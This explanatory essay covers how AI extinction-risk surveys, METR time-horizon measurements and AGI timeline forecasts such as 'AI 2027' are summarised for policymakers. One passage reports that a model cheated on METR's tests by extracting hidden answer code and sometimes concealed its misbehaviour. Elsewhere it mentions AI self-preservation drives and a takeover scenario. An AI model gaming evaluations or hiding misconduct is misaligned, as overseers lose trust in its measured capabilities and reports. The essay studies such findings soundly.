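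AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice since then, inviting about 20,000 researchers from six publication venues each time. The figures for 2022 and 2023 below come mostly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

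| Survey | Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | Future AI advances | – | 10% | 18.3% |
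| 2024 | All three versions together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% |

In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. In the 2024 survey, it was 51% across the three versions of the question combined, so the campaigners' claim of "half" now has better support than when they began using it.

Most people invited did not reply, and the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the results will be too high. Grace has some good evidence against a large bias of this kind. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The results could also be too low. *Artificial General Intelligence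 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

### Three summaries of the same answers

Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and 40% of them gave at least 10%. These three figures are close to the real results for 2023. A campaigner can accurately cite the mean of about 16% while a sceptic cites the median of 5% from the same answers.

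Suppose the two people who said 5% say 10% the next year. The median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only one point, to 17.3%. Something similar probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median for the general question doubled and the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

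An official who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean as her own probability. But in the example, one person's 80% accounts for about half of the mean, so she should first ask whether she believes that person. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that means mislead when estimates range from tiny to large, and prefers to show the whole distribution. I think that's safer for a briefing because it also shows how much the experts disagree.

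Journalists have missed some of these distinctions. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 2023 median of 5% a mean, which made the mean estimate look about a third of its actual size. Semafor reported that a majority of researchers put the chance at 5%, but the majority had put it at 5% or more.

An aide might instead ask a chatbot for an estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given answers from 0% to 100%, but the models' answers clustered at 10%. The models learned from text that includes these surveys and Hinton's interviews, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

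### How wording changes the answer

Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet researchers gave it a higher median probability in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be noise, or that a specific story seems more probable because it is easier to imagine. Noise became a much weaker explanation in 2023, because a gap as large as the one between the two groups' means would appear less than 1% of the time if the groups held the same views.

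Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made little difference to the answers. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come this century, or they may not have paid much attention to the period.

Changing the format had a far larger effect in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave some members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those from people who gave percentages. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0 or 1 than 5. She is probably right about the researchers' median, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust the public's percentages, including those in the framing experiments.

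Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told *Scientific American* that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks"). Two people who both answer 10% may therefore be imagining different events.

### Do only 3% of researchers worry about extinction?

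People who think extinction gets too much attention often cite the finding that only 3% of AI researchers name it as their main worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk made up 3.4%, and malicious use was the largest category at 10.6%.

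The categories are narrow. Another 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned humans losing agency or meaning. Adding these could raise the total from about 3% to 8.4%, still a small minority, or to less if some answers fell into more than one category.

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation. AI Impacts' respondents seem to feel this way. In the latest survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. But Ananya Karanam, one of O'Donovan's co-authors, headlined an article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. O'Donovan's survey asked respondents for their greatest worry, so it can't show that they have no others.

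O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of a headline number. But their own question allows only one worry, so it can't show how serious the others are.

### Experts and forecasters

Knowing about AI and being good at forecasting are different skills. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a much narrower event than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

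Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts, and it still isn't clear which group to trust. Superforecasters on average gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off, but the institute found that people who did better on short-term questions didn't hold systematically different views about long-term risk.

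Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such gaps by asking 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. He found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts in the first cluster also tended to know less about AI safety research. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

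Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. When Field gave the experts a short passage about AI risk to read, their views barely changed.

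Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. A policymaker who read only the abstract would underestimate how many of the experts had heard of the concept.

### Turning 30 years into one

Politicians often plan for a few years at a time, so they may want an annual figure. If the danger is constant, 10% over 30 years, as in Hinton's earlier estimates, is about 0.35% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/30)). In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% over ten years was not an unreasonable estimate (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)), which is about 1.05% a year on the same assumption.

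The risk probably varies from year to year. Today's systems may be unable to kill everyone, while the first superintelligent ones might be very dangerous. If the whole 10% fell in one five-year period, the annual risk would be about 2.1% during those years and zero in the others. A government that planned for 0.35% a year would do too little during that period, and might start too late.

The risk in each year also depends on what happened in earlier years. If people built a superintelligent system and kept control of it for a decade, that would be good evidence that the method worked, and the risk for the next decade should fall. Extending "10% over 30 years" at a constant rate gives about a 50% chance of extinction over 200 years, which nobody who gave the 30-year estimate has claimed.

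### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than complaining about wording. In their 2024 essay, Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept even if they don't share its beliefs. A probability therefore needs a justification.
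2. Past frequencies can provide one, as they do for car insurance, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI.
3. A well-tested theory can also provide one. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI, and the outcome depends on what people decide to do.
4. That leaves personal judgement. We trust a forecaster's judgement when she has a good record, but nobody can build a record on events that are unique or extremely rare.
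5. The estimates are therefore guesses that look like measurements. Governments should prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

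Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. Even if the first forecaster were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disasters (0.99^100). We can't tell from these 100 results which forecaster to believe, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

A reader of the essay on the blog then called AI Snake Oil asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against strict policies. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that such policies are unnecessary or would increase it. This is a strong objection to their recommendation, but it doesn't answer their doubts about the numbers.

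Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision not to regulate is also a bet on the future. She treats the survey answers as a reason to investigate, not as reliable forecasts. According to an automatic summary of *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus says that probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for progress, which we can check every year, but it doesn't give anyone a track record in predicting extinction.

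A comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog suggests a more useful approach: start with the decision and ask what probability would change it. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A testing law that costs $2 billion and removes a hundredth of the extinction risk would therefore be worth passing if the risk is above about 0.0045%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both far above that, so the two groups could support the law without settling their disagreement.

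With losses this large, the same calculation justifies almost any measure, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. The result also depends on assuming that the law removes a hundredth of the risk, which nobody has measured. If the law were equally likely to add a hundredth, for example by driving developers to a country with weaker rules, its expected benefit would be zero whatever the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that officials can't choose a policy from "10%" alone. But their argument doesn't show that officials should treat the risk as negligible, and an official who needs only a rough threshold can still learn something from the estimates.

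Officials can also ask for something other than a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends additional tools for describing uncertainty when there is little evidence. One simple option is to let experts give a range or say that they don't know, because an average leaves out anyone who gives no estimate. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, some respondents called it low, and others said too little was known to make an estimate.

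### What officials hear

Readers can take even a good estimate to mean something other than what its writer intended. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the assessment, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

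American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, but it differs from the climate panel's. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% on the intelligence scale and 0% to 33% on the climate panel's. A 10% chance of extinction is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale, and an official who reads that phrase could easily give the risk no further attention.

Giving numbers avoids this problem, though some analysts fear that precise numbers make guesses look rigorous and encourage recklessness. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in experiments published in 2017. Professionals who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who read them as words, and more interested in gathering information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

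Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. When the officials said they were 90% sure a statement was true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Two minutes of training improved their judgements. The questions were about checkable facts, so we can't assume officials are equally overconfident about extinction, but there is little reason to expect them to do better on a harder subject.

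Researchers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Their experiments involved several thousand people, including readers of the BBC News website. But Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that many people treat every value in a range as equally likely unless they also see a best estimate. A senator who hears "between 0.4% and 3%" may settle on the middle, although no group in the tournament gave that answer.

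### What a usable estimate must state

An official can do much more with an estimate that states five things:

- **Event.** Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a disaster that kills a million people are different events, and call for different preparations.
- **Period.** 10% within a decade is far more urgent than 10% at any time in the future.
- **Condition.** The estimate should say what it assumes about policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this well. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With practical safeguards, only five did.
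- **Method.** A survey answer, a forecast after months of debate and a remark in an interview deserve different amounts of trust. For a survey, the method includes how many people replied.
- **Spread.** The official needs to know how widely the answers differ, as well as the median or mean.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced 272 experts' ratings to a single 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm without more safeguards. It kept the definition of catastrophe, which was more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

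A careful campaigner could replace "half of AI researchers" with something like this: "In December 2024, 1,489 researchers, about one in 13 of those invited, estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. About half said at least 10%, and a quarter said at least 25%. Most versions of the question set no time limit." Even this version doesn't state what government policy the estimates assume, because the survey didn't tell the researchers what to assume.

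## How forecasts of AI progress reach policymakers

Even with a careful estimate of extinction risk, an official needs a timeline, a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive, to know how soon she has to act. In 2026 Congress heard some very short timelines, including Hinton's "maybe a year", while other forecasters still expected AGI around 2050.

### What METR's chart measures

Much of the case for short timelines comes from a chart by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Bengio and colleagues repeated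 the seven-month figure to governments in the International AI Safety Report.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. For some tasks it has only estimates.
2. It runs a model on each task six times.
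3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

We can write the curve as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original results for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These results imply a β of about 0.58, which predicts success on about 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The predicted success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 4 hours 49 minutes.

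The hours in METR's time horizon are how long the tasks take a human. AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. An agent that spends all weekend solving a thousand one-hour maths problems has still only done one-hour tasks. But people often take the horizon to be the time an AI system can work without supervision. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, presented METR's chart as showing how long AI can "keep working before it starts making mistakes". When METR published a result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* called it a "new autonomy record".

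A legislator might wrongly conclude that an AI system with a 16-hour time horizon can replace an employee for two days. METR (2026), a January note by one of the main creators of the time-horizon chart, warns against this. Some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The human completion times used to calculate horizons also come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced employees.

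Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust any single horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If METR's contractors took twice as long as real employees on every task, each horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the longest tasks would be more serious. Most of those tasks have no human timings, and METR acknowledges in its note that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

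### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
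|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is a long day. An honest adviser could give a senator either figure, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure may understate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks fairly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

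METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model would not enable fully automated AI research mainly on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The model also cheated and sometimes hid its misbehaviour, which is relevant to anyone worried about losing control of AI, but a figure in hours does not include this.

The uncertainty was already large before GPT-5.6 Sol, which was an extreme case. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

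### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

The best-known forecast that uses time horizons is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027, then automates AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

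*AI 2027* describes AGI arriving in 2027, but its authors did not all expect it that year. When they published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They treated 2027 as a plausible and perhaps the most likely single year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. But a busy reader will probably remember 2027, the only date in the title.

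Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027 and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His remarks are unusually good evidence that a forecast reached the top of a government, but weaker evidence that he believed it. They also show that a timeline does little to settle what a government should do. AI 2027 includes an ending in which the race with China leads to extinction, and Vance gave the same race as a reason America might be unable to stop.

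By late 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". He then moved his dates back towards the original ones.

| Date of forecast | Who | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario | Superintelligence | About the end of 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers | Late 2029 |
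| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and four colleagues | The same | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down much |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the move in April, including new measurements such as METR's results for newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

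Other assumptions matter far more. METR's January note points out that one setting in the group's model, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on what the setting should be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon is enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one is. They began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

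The group has also graded its own scenario, which few forecasters do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff or for AI's help with research.

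Then in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This claim concerns only how much AI speeds up the work of building AI, while the earlier 65% and 75% figures combine many predictions about AI capabilities and the industry. An official who heard both results without knowing that they measure different things could reasonably think that one must be wrong.

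That claim depends on a METR investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to internal data and staff from August to October, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The dates for 2027 therefore depend partly on data that neither Congress nor outside researchers can check.

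### Forecasts of different things

Other forecasters give later dates, but much of the difference comes from what they are forecasting.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026: "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a set of tests including a simple Turing test, school maths and a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus users, July 2026: "general AI" | One system that passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
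| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

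AI that can outperform a company's research team could arrive years before AI that can outperform a top lawyer, teacher and architect, or assemble a model car. A legislator worried about recursive self-improvement needs the forecast for research, while one planning for unemployment may need the forecasts for the other abilities.

Summaries can easily leave out the condition attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most panellists would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80%, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not is later. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" would be wrong even as a summary of these experts' views. The November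 forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that nobody slows AI down much. If Congress passed a strict law and superhuman researchers did not appear in 2027, the forecasters would not have been wrong.

Forecast dates for AGI can also change with the definition of the term, even if the technology stays the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people might later decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on one set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, but only 62.7% with neutral testing software. The puzzles' organisers added that even a perfect score would not prove that AGI had been achieved.

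### Too fast and too slow

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote just over 80% of the company's own merged code, and most other companies presumably use AI less. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was another large mistake.

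Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks had helped create. They expected the best model to score about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

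People who work on these questions full time were also surprised in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

The fastest forecast is not necessarily the best one now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths, or horizons, more than 30 times as long, and the original "AI 2027" scenario gives horizons more than 100 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly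 between June and October than either forecast would predict.

Part of that gap arises because company staff know their own systems and work faster than METR's contractors, but METR estimates that this makes at most about a tenfold difference. Experts have tended to underestimate AI performance on tests, while some of those who forecast the fastest progress expected test performance to turn into useful work sooner than it did. An official who hears that AI has passed an exam earlier than forecast should therefore ask what has changed in practice. The acceleration at Anthropic might be one such change, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it.

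### What Bernie Sanders told the Senate

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. His main claim about timing was that AI could become smarter than human beings, "which most scientists believe could happen in the very near future". NDTV Profit published the text of the speech as he posted it.

Nobody has surveyed scientists in general about AI progress, so the closest evidence comes from AI researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected slower progress. The national security specialists surveyed in 2026 did not expect superintelligence until 2038. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% of respondents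 thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, though other methods might.

Sanders said "could", which is much weaker than "will", and the 2023 survey gives him some support if "could" covers a 10% chance. But most listeners probably took him to mean that scientists expect superhuman AI soon, which no broad survey shows. The surveys may also be out of date, because researchers answered the 2023 questions before the first reasoning models and the Institute's panel answered before METR's November report. He could have said, "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a 10% chance of this by 2027, and some leading forecasters now think it likely." That is nearly as alarming and would be difficult to refute.

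He seems to have got his impression from the people he quoted. He named ten, including Hinton, Bengio and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and all are worried. Most work or have worked at AI companies. They may know more than the average researcher about unreleased systems, but their views do not show what most scientists think. He also described the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* as scientists, although they had signed as employees of AI companies.

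Other parts of the speech were more careful. Sanders quoted Paul Christiano, whom he introduced as a member of OpenAI's board, as saying that an AI takeover was like a coin flip if AI stays on "the most rapid trajectory". Sanders kept that condition, though the quotation would have been more frightening without it. He also gave a rough period, "a few decades", for Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. He told the Senate that his critics might be right, but he did not name a scientist among them or explain their reasons.

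### From a delay to a halt

Sanders's description of Anthropic's latest decision was less accurate. On 30 November Amodei had published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, announcing that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment.

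Amodei stressed that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that there was no credible concern of a security incident either. Amodei also rejected a general pause, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Instead, he asked Congress for mandatory testing and a speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

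Two days later Sanders said that Anthropic was delaying development of its latest model "because of its fears that it will escape human control". He had some basis for this, since alignment work is partly about control. But he left out the protection against theft, and he implied that Anthropic was afraid of a particular model, which it had not yet begun to pretrain. He then asked the Senate to pause advanced AI without mentioning that Amodei had just argued against a pause.

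Common Dreams (2026) went further in its report on the speech, writing that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" over fears of losing control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, also used "halts" in its headline, although the article correctly gave the training delay as six weeks. The claim of a halt may have come from combining this delay with another measure in the essay, a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Even together, the two measures did not halt development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic had released two models on 9 November.

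The mistake was avoidable, since IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* covered the same speech and correctly described a delay in training. A legislator who believes the mistaken, stronger version might conclude that a leading company has found something terrifying, or that voluntary restraint already works and no law is needed.

Even the accurate version is hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software developer's newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a commercial risk in its share prospectus of 26 October, where members of Congress could have read about it five weeks before it became news.

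### Whether missed dates cost credibility

One tech newsletter writer says he has heard the same warnings since 2019. Decades ago, Shlomo Breznitz demonstrated in the laboratory what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. People who had been warned of an unpleasant event that never came reacted less to the next warning.

The best evidence from real disasters comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but the researchers adjusted for several of them. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents who had been through two hurricane alerts in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms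 had little influence on whether they decided to leave.

One possible explanation for the difference is that people forgive a false alarm when they understand why it was reasonable. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested a similar idea by asking participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not clearly help, but adding the probability of frost led participants to follow the advice more and make better decisions. A forecaster who says "20% by the end of 2027" tells people in advance that the event probably won't happen by then, which readers can't learn from a title that gives only a year.

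These studies cover warnings that people can check within hours or days, and most of their participants were not officials. A closer parallel may be the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the head of the agency responsible lost his job.

The evidence from AI is anecdotal. In August 2025, after GPT-5's disappointing launch, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, although "AI 2027" had not predicted superintelligence by then. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to "around 2030" a few months later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan suggested that the project change its name. So the title did lose its authors some credibility with the people they most needed to persuade. Dozens of members of Congress still responded to Jacob Coxon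 in September 2026, although most of them had probably never followed the forecasts.

A forecaster who corrects himself in public may also draw more criticism than one who keeps quiet. Kokotajlo's critics could quote his new dates because he published them. If that makes other forecasters vaguer, officials will have no way to tell which of them are reliable.

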